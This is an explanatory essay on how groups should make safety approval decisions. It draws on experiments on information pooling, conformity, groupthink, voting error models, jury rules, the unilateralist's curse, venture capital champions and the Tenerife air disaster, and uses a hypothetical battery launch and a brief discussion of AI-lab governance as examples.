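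Google has long had a reputation for a looser kind of consensus. For ten years Eric Schmidt, its chief executive, ran the company jointly with its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. When Schmidt handed the job to Page in 2011, he praised the shared wisdom of the arrangement but said the change would speed up decisions and make responsibility clearer. In a later book, Schmidt and his colleague Jonathan Rosenberg argued that real consensus requires open disagreement first, and that somebody has to set a deadline and end the debate. In 2021 the New York Times reported that current and former executives still thought Google had become bureaucratic and biased towards inaction. These are impressions, mostly about products and acquisitions, and executives frustrated by delays are poorly placed to notice the bad decisions those delays prevented.

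### What only one person knows

Groups are often bad at pooling what they know, though a group with varied knowledge ought to do well if its members talk until they have shared all of it. The battery company's reviewers, for example, have each examined something different, and together they know more than any one of them.

The classic experiment is in Stasser and Titus's *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). Groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good attributes against four each for B and C. All three had four bad attributes. In some groups, every member read all the information. In others, each member saw only two of A's good attributes but all four of the bad ones. In one version, each member also saw all of B's good attributes and only one of the bad ones. The members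 of each group still had all the information between them, and the instructions warned them that others in the group might know things they didn't.

When every member had all the information, 83 per cent of the groups chose A, compared with 18 per cent when the researchers divided the information among the members. If anything, discussion made the choices worse. In the groups whose information favoured B, support for B rose from 61 per cent of members before the discussion to 75 per cent after it. Across the whole experiment, 30 of the 31 groups that started with a majority or all of their members supporting one candidate chose that candidate.

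Stasser and Titus explain this partly by probability. If each person who knows a fact has a 30 per cent chance of bringing it up, a fact that all five reviewers know will come up with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. A fact that only one of them knows has a 30 per cent chance. Adding more people to the meeting makes the common facts more likely to come up, but not the private one. People also tend to remember and mention facts that support what they already think. After the discussions, members of the groups with divided information recalled more of the winner's good points than before, although most of them had known those points from the start.

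Disagreement alone did not solve the problem. Stasser and Titus arranged some groups so that half the members leaned towards B and half towards C, expecting the argument to bring out A's merits. Only 12 per cent of those groups chose A. Every group with divided information that chose A had started with at least two members who favoured him, which is discouraging for a reviewer whose view no one else shares.

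Later experiments have repeatedly found the same thing. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 such studies in 2012. According to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the crucial information was scattered among members than when everyone had it. Larger groups tended to talk for longer and spend more of that time on what everyone already knew. *Quality of group decisions by board members* applies the same findings to company boards, which often recruit people for their different expertise but may then not hear what those people know.

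Stasser and Titus deliberately arranged the facts so that first impressions would be wrong, so the 18 per cent figure does not estimate how often real groups succeed. In ordinary life the early favourite may well be the best choice. An overheating cell is also more memorable than the facts used in the experiment, such as a student politician's views on dormitory visiting hours. But a dangerous product that has passed most of its tests is much like the experiment, because everyone knows the reassuring facts and only one person knows the worrying one. The chair could make sure that everyone has read the temperature records, and begin by asking each person what they know that the others may not.

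### Silence, bargains and signatures

Even a reviewer who remembers the crucial fact may decide not to mention it. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged the length of lines after hearing several actors all give the same obviously wrong answer. They repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time, and much less often when one actor disagreed with the others.

People may also go along with a group when far more is at stake. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) describes Clark McCauley's reanalysis of six American government decisions that scholars had blamed on pressure to agree. McCauley concluded that in two of them, the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation of the Vietnam War, advisers publicly went along with a view they did not privately accept. In the other four, they seem to have been sincerely convinced. A chair who heard no objections would have had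 trouble telling whether the advisers agreed or were only going along.

Resnick warns that in a poll, people with an essential concern may keep it to themselves once they see that nearly everyone wants to go ahead, and that the wording and order of the questions can change the result. A chair who thinks the group agrees should say so and ask for objections. Asking helps only if people feel able to object. The battery company could instead ask all five reviewers to write down their opinions before hearing one another's, so that the fifth reviewer's objection is already on paper when the meeting starts.

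People seeking consensus may also be tempted to trade objections. Resnick describes two engineers who each have a sound complaint about the other's proposal. They agree to drop their complaints and put both proposals into the standard, which then has two unsolved problems. In other cases, a weary objector gives up and says, "Forget it, do what you want". Resnick calls this capitulation and does not count it as consensus, because nobody has answered the objection.

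Vague wording can also let people agree without resolving an objection. Suppose the battery company's draft approval says that no cell exceeded its design temperature, and the fifth reviewer refuses to sign because two cells did. Someone suggests "thermal performance was acceptable under normal conditions", and everybody signs because each of them can decide what "acceptable" and "normal" mean. The battery is as dangerous as before. A compromise that capped the charging speed would have changed the product, so a useful check is whether anyone will do anything differently because of the agreement. Resnick bases his account of these bargains on long experience of working groups, and nobody seems to have counted how common they are.

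Each signer may also rely on the others to check. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes research on social loafing, the tendency of people to put in less effort in a group than they would alone. Researchers have observed it in tug of war, for example, where the members share responsibility for failure and nobody can single out the person who didn't pull. Five reviewers who all sign a statement that the battery is safe are in much the same position. It seems better for each to certify something specific, such as the heat tests or the charging software, so that none of them can assume a colleague has done the checking.

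### Delay and the default

While a group argues, the default applies, so people who prefer the default can win by continuing to argue. American drug regulation shows why the choice of default matters. Until 1962, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) unless the agency objected. In September 1960 the FDA received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who reviewed it, thought the safety evidence was inadequate and asked for more, which restarted the 60 days. She did this repeatedly, despite pressure from the company, until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects in late 1961. In 1962 Congress reversed the default by requiring FDA approval before any new drug could go on sale.

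Now suppose a panel of five had reviewed thalidomide, could act only by consensus, and included only one member with doubts, Kelsey. Under the old law, the panel could not have agreed to object, so the drug would have gone on sale after 60 days. Under the new law, the same panel could not have agreed to approve the drug, so the deadlock would have protected the public by keeping it off the market.

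Now that a drug needs explicit approval before it can be sold, a deadlock over a good drug keeps it from patients who need it. But a company that combines consensus with a fixed launch date is closer to the old law, which let a drug go on sale unless the FDA objected in time. The company may also have no one like Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who held up thalidomide, to delay the launch.

### Evidence that groups decide well

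The case for groups is stronger than these failures suggest. The economist Alan Blinder finished a term as vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve believing that committees are slow to change course. Blinder and Morgan (2000) tested that belief in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, using two experiments in which Princeton students played the same games alone and in groups of five.

In the first experiment, a computer drew balls from an electronic urn that was half red and half blue. At a random point in the first ten draws, the mixture changed to 70 per cent of one colour, and the players had to say which. They earned 60 points for a correct answer and lost one point for each draw they waited after the change. Individuals got the colour right 84.3 per cent of the time and groups 89.3 per cent. Groups waited 6.6 draws after the change and individuals 6.4, a difference small enough to be due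 to chance.

In the second experiment, the students ran a simulated economy for 20 quarters. They set interest rates to keep unemployment near 5 per cent and inflation near 2 per cent, while random noise partly hid a lasting shock to the economy. The average score was 88.3 out of 100 for groups and 85.3 for individuals. Groups first changed the interest rate 2.30 quarters after the shock and individuals after 2.45 quarters, again not a significant difference. Blinder and Morgan (2008), in *Leadership in Groups*, repeated the game with 252 students at Berkeley and found a wider gap in scores, with 86.6 for groups and 81.1 for individuals.

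Blinder and Morgan measured speed by how much data people wanted before acting, so "no more slowly" means that groups wanted no more data than individuals did. They are quite certain that groups took longer by the clock. The amount of data matters more than the length of the meeting for setting interest rates or for a product launch that is weeks away, but not for an outage.

Requiring unanimity made little difference to accuracy in the urn game. Groups that needed all five votes were right 89.5 per cent of the time, and groups that needed three were right 89.2 per cent of the time. The unanimous groups even acted on slightly less data. Blinder and Morgan noticed that once three or four students agreed, the others almost always joined them immediately. It is reassuring that the groups rarely deadlocked, but worrying for safety that each student had a veto and hardly anyone used it. They may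 have had no reason to, since they had all seen the same balls. A reviewer with private evidence has a much better reason to hold out, but would face the same pressure to agree.

These results do not show that consensus beats a good sole decider. The individuals in the experiments played without advice, whereas a sole decider is supposed to hear from everyone first. At Berkeley, about half the groups had a leader, the student with the best individual score, and these groups did no better than the rest. But the leaders, who earned double points, could only announce the group's decision and break ties, not overrule anyone. It also isn't clear why groups did better than individuals. The published version of the Princeton work, *Are two heads better than one?*, rejects the simplest theories, in which a group just follows its average, median or best player, and concludes that the interaction between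 members seems to matter.

*A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions* combined 126 results from 33 articles and found that, overall, groups made riskier decisions than individuals. A company that wants caution will therefore have to build it into the default decision and the standard of evidence.

### Groupthink and its critics

The best-known argument against consensus is the psychologist Irving Janis's theory of groupthink. Janis proposed in 1972 that a close-knit group can want agreement so much that it stops examining its choice, especially if it is under stress, cut off from outside experts and led by someone who has already stated a preference. Members then suppress their doubts, overlook alternatives and decide badly. Janis developed the theory from disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion, and others have since applied it to many more, including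 the launch of the space shuttle Challenger.

Groupthink theory is widely known but has little empirical support. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years. None confirmed the full sequence Janis proposed, in which certain conditions produce the symptoms of groupthink and those symptoms lead to defective decision-making. In laboratory experiments, how much group members liked one another had little effect, and few experiments produced the poor decisions the theory predicts. A critique in *The Psychologist* also finds no empirical support for the idea that close-knit groups produce the whole pattern.

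Case studies support Janis's theory more than the experiments do, but someone who already knows that a decision ended in disaster can easily find symptoms of groupthink in the records. Parts of the theory still seem to hold up. Esser describes an analysis of ten historical decisions in which faults in an organisation's structure and procedures predicted excessive pressure to agree, while closeness between members did not. Another study, of 19 international crises, found that worse decision procedures were associated with worse outcomes. The jury in the trial of the carmaker John DeLorean met five of Janis's conditions for groupthink but showed no symptoms, which the researchers attributed mainly to its methodical approach. The battery company therefore has little reason to worry about friendships among its reviewers, but it should be concerned if the chief executive opens the meeting by saying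 that the lorries are loaded, because the experiments show that a directive leader can cut a discussion short.

### Real and assigned dissent

A popular remedy for too much agreement is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the proposal whatever they really think. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups that had an assigned devil's advocate with groups that included a person who sincerely held a minority view. The sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions than the devil's advocate did, whether or not the group knew the advocate's own opinion. In an earlier study, a devil's advocate had mostly prompted people to think of further reasons for what they already believed.

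Charlan Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. Someone playing a part has no reason to change their mind when you make a good point, and you have little reason to change yours. Nemeth also says a sincere challenge can free other people to think for themselves even when the challenger is wrong. This gives a company a reason to tolerate reviewers who raise false alarms.

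In an experiment with scattered information like Stasser and Titus's, *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that simply talked. They also had more personal conflict, and the benefit might shrink if the crucial facts were harder to uncover. This result is compatible with the earlier finding, which compared a devil's advocate with a real dissenter rather than with having neither. An assigned critic is probably worth having when everyone agrees. The battery company already has a real dissenter, so its best policy is to listen to the fifth reviewer rather than ask one of the other four to play devil's advocate.

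### People with nothing to gain

A consensus may include only people who stand to gain from launching on time. Everyone at the battery company's meeting may lose something if the launch is delayed, and none of the customers' neighbours is there.

William Saunders worked on safety at OpenAI for three years before resigning, partly over how the company made decisions. One of his complaints was that the chief executive could override the internal safety advisers. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he argues that when developers of advanced AI face a choice that carries some risk of disaster, they should seek the broadest legitimate authority they can, and at the very least involve people without a conflict of interest. He thinks such conflicts can be more than financial, because people who have spent years building something and trying to make it safe may find it hard to believe that it is dangerous.

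Saunders asks for disinterested people to be involved. There is a case for going further and requiring their agreement:

- The people who would bear much of the harm have not consented to it, and usually nobody can ask them all.
- People who profit from a release tend to underestimate its dangers, even when they are trying to be honest.
- If well-informed people with no stake in the outcome still disagree about whether something is safe, then its safety is in real doubt.

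The first two premises support giving the decision, or at least a veto, to people without a stake. The third supports requiring consensus among them rather than a majority vote. The third premise is the weakest, because there may always be one expert who disagrees, and a rule that treats every disagreement as real doubt would block almost everything. The IETF's approach would help by requiring a dissenting panel member to give reasons and the others to answer them, while preventing the member from blocking a decision indefinitely without an argument.

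It can be hard to find panel members without a stake in the decision, because the people who understand a new technology best often work for the companies that make it, or hope to. Members without a stake may also block proposals too readily, and whoever appoints the panel can pack it. Opening the decision to the wider public would make packing harder, but many of those deciding would then know little about the question.

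Saunders also thinks that benefits only slightly larger than the costs could not justify imposing a serious risk on others, although benefits ten times the costs might, if the estimates were reliable enough. Independent reviewers should check the calculation. These requirements would matter even if no one on the panel had a stake in the outcome, since people can sincerely agree on a poor estimate.

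*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that Congress authorise a board of technical experts to approve or reject major steps in a hypothetical government-backed project to build highly capable AI, such as training a new model or giving a system wider permissions. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint, so that the people managing the risks would not also be measuring them.

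A company could similarly give a panel only part of the decision. The product would stay on hold until the panel agreed that the danger was acceptably low. The chief executive would still decide whether to launch, when, and at what price. For the home battery, the panel might be three fire-safety engineers who own no shares in the company and receive the same fee whether or not the batteries ship on Monday.

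## How often each decision rule errs

When three fire-safety engineers review a product, the decision rule affects how many of their mistakes lead to releasing a dangerous product or blocking a safe one. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied how an organisation's structure combines the errors of the people in it. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) compared hierarchies, in which every level must approve a project, with "polyarchies", in which any one unit can approve it alone. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) extended the comparison to committees that need a minimum number of votes. The projects were investments, but the same calculations apply to decisions about product safety.

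### Three fallible reviewers

Suppose each engineer wrongly rejects 20 per cent of safe products and wrongly approves 20 per cent of unsafe ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so when one engineer misses a fault, the others are no more likely to miss it.

If all three engineers must approve a release, the panel releases an unsafe product only when all three are wrong, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. But it releases a safe product only when all three are right, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2 per cent, so it blocks 48.8 per cent of safe products. If any one engineer may release the product, the panel releases 48.8 per cent of unsafe products and blocks 0.8 per cent of safe ones.

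A majority is wrong when two or three engineers are. Exactly two can be wrong in three ways, each with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 3.2 per cent. Adding the 0.8 per cent chance that all three are wrong gives 10.4 per cent, both for wrong approvals and for wrong rejections. In general, if each of *n* members approves with probability *p*, the probability that at least *k* approve is the sum of C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ for every *j* from *k* to *n*, where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members from *n*.

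To compare the rules, the company needs to assign a loss to each error. Suppose one product in ten is unsafe, a wrongful release causes a loss of 100 and a wrongful block causes a loss of 1. The expected loss per product is then 0.1 × 100 × the wrongful release rate, plus 0.9 × 1 × the wrongful block rate. For unanimity this is 0.08 + 0.44, or 0.52.

| Rule | Unsafe products released | Safe products blocked | Expected cost |
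|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 20% | 2.18 |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 48.8% | 0.52 |
| Two of three must approve | 10.4% | 10.4% | 1.13 |
| Any one may release | 48.8% | 0.8% | 4.89 |
| One expert, wrong 5% of the time, decides | 5% | 5% | 0.55 |
| Hold everything | 0% | 100% | 0.90 |

Unanimity has the lowest expected loss, even though it blocks nearly half of the safe products. The last row shows that a company relying on one ordinary reviewer, or on a majority of three, would do better to release nothing. Given the losses assumed here, a release is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is below 1 in 101, or about 1 per cent. Out of 100 products, a single reviewer would approve 72 of the 90 safe ones and 2 of the 10 unsafe ones, so an approved product still has a 2.7 per cent chance of being unsafe. After three approvals, the chance is 0.17 per cent.

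These results depend heavily on the share of products that are unsafe. If it were one in a thousand instead of one in ten, the average loss per product would be 0.49 under unanimity, 0.11 under majority rule and only 0.06 if any one engineer could approve a release. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that a committee should require more votes when it faces a worse set of projects. This is hard for a company to apply to a new kind of product, because nobody knows what share is unsafe.

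They also show that a larger committee should require more votes, but that the requirement should grow more slowly than the committee. With five reviewers of the same quality, requiring all five to approve gives a loss of 0.61, which is worse than unanimity among three. Requiring four of the five gives a loss of only 0.30. The model treats reviewers as interchangeable, but at the battery company only the fifth reviewer ran the heat tests. The model therefore leaves out this difference when it seems to support launching on Monday with the other four reviewers satisfied.

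### Shared errors and Condorcet's theorem

The case for adding reviewers long predates Sah and Stiglitz's work. Condorcet's jury theorem, proved in 1785, shows that if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. By majority vote, three of the engineers are right 89.6 per cent of the time, five 94.2 per cent and eleven 98.8 per cent.

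The theorem's result reverses when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, which could easily happen with a subtle fault. If each of three engineers has a 40 per cent chance of noticing the fault, a majority will notice it only 35 per cent of the time, so the vote does worse than one engineer would. At least one of them will notice it 78 per cent of the time, so a rule that lets a single objector hold the product catches more than twice as many of these faults as a majority vote.

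The assumption that the engineers err independently is also weak. They may all rely on the same faulty test rig, or go along with whoever speaks first. Suppose that for half of all products the three engineers reach the same verdict, right or wrong, as if they were one person. The cost of unanimity is then 1.35, halfway between 0.52 and 2.18. Unanimity becomes worse than holding everything once the engineers share a verdict in this way on about 23 per cent of products.

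An expert who errs 5 per cent of the time has a cost of 0.55, only slightly higher than that of three independent engineers who must agree. If the engineers were even slightly prone to making the same errors, the expert would have the lower cost. But the company would need to know the expert's error rate quite precisely, since a rate of 6 per cent would raise the cost to 0.65.

### One person who sees all the evidence

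Sah and Stiglitz assume that each member reduces everything they know to a yes or a no. They chose this assumption because sharing all the evidence takes time and effort, but a vote leaves out much of what members know. An engineer who is nearly certain of danger and one who has a slight doubt each count as one "no".

Now suppose the engineers report to one person, who can see how strong each one's evidence is. Each engineer gives the product a safety score. Scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.84 for safe products and −0.84 for unsafe ones. An engineer who approves every product with a score above zero errs 20 per cent of the time, as before.

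The decider averages the three scores, which cancels out some of the error. Because releasing an unsafe product does much more harm than blocking a safe one, the cut-off for release should be above zero. An average score of *m* is *e*^(5.05*m*) times as likely to come from a safe product as from an unsafe one. The decider should release only when this ratio is above 11.1, which is the possible loss from releasing unsafe products (0.1 × 100) divided by the possible loss from blocking safe ones (0.9 × 1). Solving for *m* gives a cut-off of 2.41 ÷ 5.05, or 0.48. With that cut-off, the decider releases 1.1 per cent of unsafe products and blocks 26 per cent of safe ones, for an expected loss of 0.35. A cut-off of zero would release 7.2 per cent of unsafe products and block 7.2 per cent of safe ones, for an expected loss of 0.79.

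Comparing this with the unanimous vote's 0.52 is not quite fair, because the decider chose the best cut-off while the voters kept theirs at zero. In the next table, the voters also choose their cut-off, and all three use the same one.

| Rule | Cost with cut-off at zero | Cost with the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides alone | 2.18 | 0.77 |
| Any one may release | 4.89 | 0.63 |
| All three must approve | 0.52 | 0.51 |
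| Two of three must approve | 1.13 | 0.48 |
| One person decides on all three scores | 0.79 | 0.35 |

Once people demand the right amount of evidence, the voting rule matters far less than it first appeared to, and a majority does slightly better than unanimity. One well-informed decider still does better than any voting rule, which is the strongest argument for a sole decider in the model.

This advantage depends on how the decider weighs the harm from a wrongful release. If the decider counts that harm at a tenth of its true size, perhaps because most of it falls on other people, the cut-off drops to 0.02. Unsafe products then get through 6.8 per cent of the time, about six times as often as when the harm is counted in full, and the true expected cost rises from 0.35 to 0.75. A decider who counts the harm at about a fifth of its true size does only as well as the original unanimous vote.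 Exaggerating the harm is a less serious mistake, since counting it at ten times its true size raises the expected cost only to 0.52.

The advice also has to be honest and complete. If one engineer says nothing, the decider has only two scores to average, and the best achievable cost is 0.52, no better than the original vote. If all three engineers speak but add half a point to their scores to please a decider who wants to launch, and the decider doesn't realise, the cost is 0.84. Real deciders also tend to give other people's opinions too little weight, which the model leaves out.

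Voters can have bad incentives too, but unanimity gives some protection against them. If one of the three engineers always votes yes, the loss under the unanimous rule rises from 0.52 to 0.72. If two do, it rises to 2.18, the same as relying on a single reviewer. When a sole decider has a stake in the launch, nobody else's vote can offset it. To achieve the loss of 0.35, a company with a sole decider must therefore make sure that bad news reaches the decider undistorted and that the decider bears, or at least counts, the harm to everyone else. A company that votes can partly do without these safeguards.

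Incentives can also push reviewers to block too much. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* models experts who lose esteem if they vote for an innovation that turns out badly, and cites the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration as an example. Nobody blames an expert in the same way when the committee rejects a drug that would have helped patients.

### Votes that hide what people know

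Voting can conceal information even when everyone wants the right answer. In 1998 Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed why with a model of juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if the other eleven vote guilty. A juror who realizes this may treat those eleven votes as evidence of guilt and vote guilty despite private doubts. When every juror reasons this way, requiring unanimity can lead to more convictions of innocent people than majority rule would.

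The same reasoning could affect five equally good reviewers who must all approve a release. Suppose one sees a sign of danger. Her vote matters only if the other four approve, and with four approvals and one danger sign, the chance that the product is unsafe is 0.17 per cent. That is well below the 1 per cent limit, so she should apparently vote yes. But if everyone did this, all five would approve everything, and their approvals would no longer be evidence of safety. In the stable outcome, reviewers who see danger still approve about 15 per cent of the time. The panel then releases 0.34 per cent of unsafe products, about ten times as many as it would if everyone voted on their own evidence.

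*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* put participants into groups of three or six, and varied the number of votes needed and whether members could talk before voting. As the theory predicted, many participants under unanimity voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. But the groups did not behave as predicted, and unanimity still led to fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule.

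Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* replied to the theory by adding two features of real juries, discussion before the vote and the possibility of a mistrial. If the jurors want the same thing and can talk, they have little reason to hide what they know, and unanimity can again be the best rule. At the battery company, the fifth reviewer should therefore describe the hot cells before anyone votes. The reasoning that would lead her to drop her objection also assumes that the other four have evidence as good as hers, which they don't.

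Piezunka and Schilke, in *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, found a related effect in business decisions. In the first of their ten experiments, 140 MBA students in small teams voted on whether to invest in nine startups. Some teams invested if one member voted yes, and others needed two yes votes. Students were more willing to vote yes when they could not commit the team alone. They approved an average of 3.89 startups when two votes were needed and 2.86 when one was enough.

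Some of this adjustment is sensible. In the worked example, the best cut-off for each engineer falls from about 1.7 if any one of them may release the product to 0.65 under majority rule and −0.1 under unanimity. But because signers adjust, a company that adds a signature cannot assume that the existing signers will stay as strict as they were. If it adds a third signature to a form, all three people may read the test results a little less sceptically.

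### The unilateralist's curse

Letting any one person release a product was by far the most dangerous rule in the first table. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe how groups can end up with this rule without choosing it. If several well-meaning people can each take some action alone, the person who most overestimates its value will be the one who acts. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, but the one who did was Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who thought a few rabbits could do little harm.

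In one model, each person's estimate of an action's value equals the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, one person has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile. With four people, the chance that at least one of them thinks so is about 50 per cent, and it rises as the group grows. This is almost the reverse of Condorcet's theorem, because the outcome depends on the group's highest estimate instead of its typical one.

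Letting only one person decide removes the group's bias towards acting, even if that person is chosen arbitrarily. Bostrom and colleagues consider a rule that only the tallest person may act. The tallest person is no wiser than the others, but their errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. In the paper's calculations, a majority vote did better still. It is also less affected by one person's bias, and people are more likely to accept it.

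The same mathematics applies to vetoes. If every member of a group can block an action, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group blocks too much. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution. Whether a company should worry more about its most optimistic member or its most pessimistic one depends on how bad each error is. In the battery example, wrongly releasing the product is a hundred times as bad as wrongly blocking it.

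One objection is that sensible people would allow for the curse, and *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* points out that the central result depends on agents who don't. Bostrom and colleagues largely anticipated this, and calculated how much more cautious people should be when others can also act. When any one engineer can release a product, such caution reduces the loss from 4.89 to 0.63, as the second table above shows. But it requires each engineer to know how many others could act, and to accept that their own confidence is partly a sign of error.

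*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes the historical objection that people who acted without permission have often done a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it isn't clear their principle would have improved history. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most of the people with access to them presumably would not have. They reply that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons, so some unilateral action brought them closer to the right amount of deference. This is a good argument for letting people publish unwelcome information, but a much weaker one for letting someone release a product that colleagues think might catch fire.

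Having a sole decider within each company does not prevent the unilateralist's curse between companies. If five battery makers can each sell the same unsafe design, and each has one decider who independently has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one company will sell it is 67 per cent.

### Powerful chief executives

If a group's errors partly cancel out, companies where one person makes the big decisions should have more extreme results, both good and bad. *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, 2005) tested this with data on 336 large American companies from 1992 to 1999. The researchers could not observe who made each decision, so they measured power by whether the chief executive had founded the company, was the only executive on the board, or also held the other main titles, such as chairman and president.

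Adams and colleagues found that share returns varied more in companies with powerful chief executives. The evidence was strongest for founders, and the results were similar for profits relative to assets. But founders may be drawn to riskier businesses, and boards may give chief executives more power in some circumstances than in others. The researchers tested for these other explanations and concluded that the results were consistent with power causing the variability. Their sample came from the 1998 Fortune 500, a list of the largest American firms, so any that had collapsed before then would be missing.

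More variable performance is not necessarily worse on average, and the theory makes no clear prediction either way. Zheng, a researcher at Oxford's business school, found that boards were less likely to dismiss powerful chief executives in uncertain times, and that these executives performed better without being paid more. Zheng suggests that they can act quickly and may be more willing to share information with the board. If so, job security may make a decision-maker more open about bad news.

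Concentrating power can also make the quality of decision-makers less predictable. In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) modelled organisations in which managers appoint other managers. Managers' quality varied more over time in centralised systems, because a very good or very bad person at the top influences more of the appointments. A company that does well under one excellent decision-maker therefore has to consider who will choose the next one.

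### Why investors want a champion

Some organisations deliberately let one supporter of a proposal overrule everyone else. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020), in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, surveyed 55 of the largest American venture capital firms and received replies from 35. For the youngest startups, 60 per cent of the firms let a single partner make an investment whatever the others thought. Another 30 per cent let one partner do so unless someone used a veto. The same firms mostly switched to majority or unanimous voting for more mature companies.

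Malenko and colleagues report that the firms' stated reason was to avoid missing exceptional startups (*Catching outliers*, the version the Journal of Finance accepted in 2024). Over half of venture-backed startups fail completely, while a few make enormous profits. The investor Marc Andreessen complained that averaging partners' scores produces companies with "no big flaws but no great strengths".

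The researchers' explanation relies on heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are fairly common. When several quantities with such distributions add up to an extreme total, usually one of them is enormous and the rest are ordinary. An outstanding startup is therefore likely to be brilliant in one respect and mediocre in others, and most partners will see only the mediocre parts. In Malenko and colleagues' numerical example, with five partners and 25 investments, the chance of finding at least one company that returns ten times the money was 55.7 per cent with a champion rule, 20.2 per cent with a majority and 15 per cent with unanimity.

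The rule may not work as well in practice. Piezunka and Schilke describe how the venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson adopted it after missing several successful startups. The partners suddenly became much less inclined to vote yes, and the change did not have the effect the firm wanted. The model also requires partners to have similar interests. If they gain personally from their pet projects, they will champion too many bad ones, and ordinary voting becomes the better rule.

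A safety decision has almost the opposite payoffs from a startup investment. An investor who puts 1 into each of 25 startups can lose everything on 24 of them and still make a profit of 25 if the last one returns 50. A manufacturer that earns 1 from each of 24 safe products and causes 100 in damage with the twenty-fifth loses 76 overall. An investor can lose only the money invested, and the gains have no obvious limit. The gains from a dangerous product are fairly predictable, but the losses can be enormous and often fall on other people.

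The argument for champions therefore supports a different rule when the extreme outcomes are disasters. If the harm from different faults is heavy-tailed, a disastrous product will probably have one terrible fault and be ordinary otherwise, so most reviewers will find nothing wrong with it. The company should then let one well-informed objector delay the product's release, for the same reason that a venture capital firm lets one enthusiast invest in a startup. The condition about interests still applies, since someone who gains by objecting will object too often. The battery company's fifth reviewer gains nothing from a delay and has two temperature readings that nobody can explain, so the lorries should not leave until someone can explain them.

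## Command authority in the cockpit

The law puts one person in charge of an aircraft in flight, which cannot stop while people argue the way a company can leave a disputed battery in the warehouse. The US rule, eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft's operation and "the final authority" on it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot in command may break the ordinary flight rules as far as the emergency demands, but must send the regulator a written report on request.

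The international equivalent is in *Rules of the Air*, from ICAO, the United Nations civil aviation agency. It makes pilots in command responsible "whether manipulating the controls or not", as quoted in The Wise Pilot's *Pilot-In-Command Responsibilities*. They may depart from the rules only when safety makes it absolutely necessary.

An airliner's captain is the pilot in command, and the first officer is the second pilot. One of them, the flying pilot, works the controls or the autopilot, while the other, the monitoring pilot, watches the instruments and checks what the flying pilot does. They usually swap roles on alternate flights, so the first officer flies about half the time while the captain remains in command. This lets researchers compare a commander who also does the hands-on work with one who only supervises it.

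### Tenerife and Portland

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s were on the same runway in fog in Tenerife. A bomb at another airport had diverted them there, along with so many other aircraft that the two 747s had to taxi on the runway. The captain of the KLM aircraft was the airline's head of 747 training. His first officer had flown 747s for fewer than 100 hours.

When the captain started to open the throttles, the first officer told him that they did not yet have clearance from air traffic control. The captain stopped and told him to ask for it. The controller then gave them the route to fly after take-off, but not permission to take off. The captain began the take-off while the first officer was still reading the route back. The controller told them to stand by, but the Pan Am crew were transmitting at the same moment, and the two messages interfered with each other in the KLM cockpit.

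A few seconds later, the KLM flight engineer heard Pan Am promise to report when it had left the runway. "Is he not clear, that Pan American?" he asked. The captain answered emphatically that it was and continued the takeoff. The two planes collided, killing 583 people.

The Spanish investigators blamed the captain for taking off without clearance. They suggested that his prestige had made it hard for the other two to imagine him making such a mistake. The Dutch authorities put more weight on misunderstandings over the radio. *Effects of Flight Crew Role Assignment on Aviation Accidents and Incidents* (Becker and Ayton, 2024) lists the steep difference in authority between the crew members among the contributing factors. But the first officer's objection had worked about a minute earlier, when he stated a fact that the captain could not dispute. The engineer asked a question, which a confident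 captain could answer wrongly.

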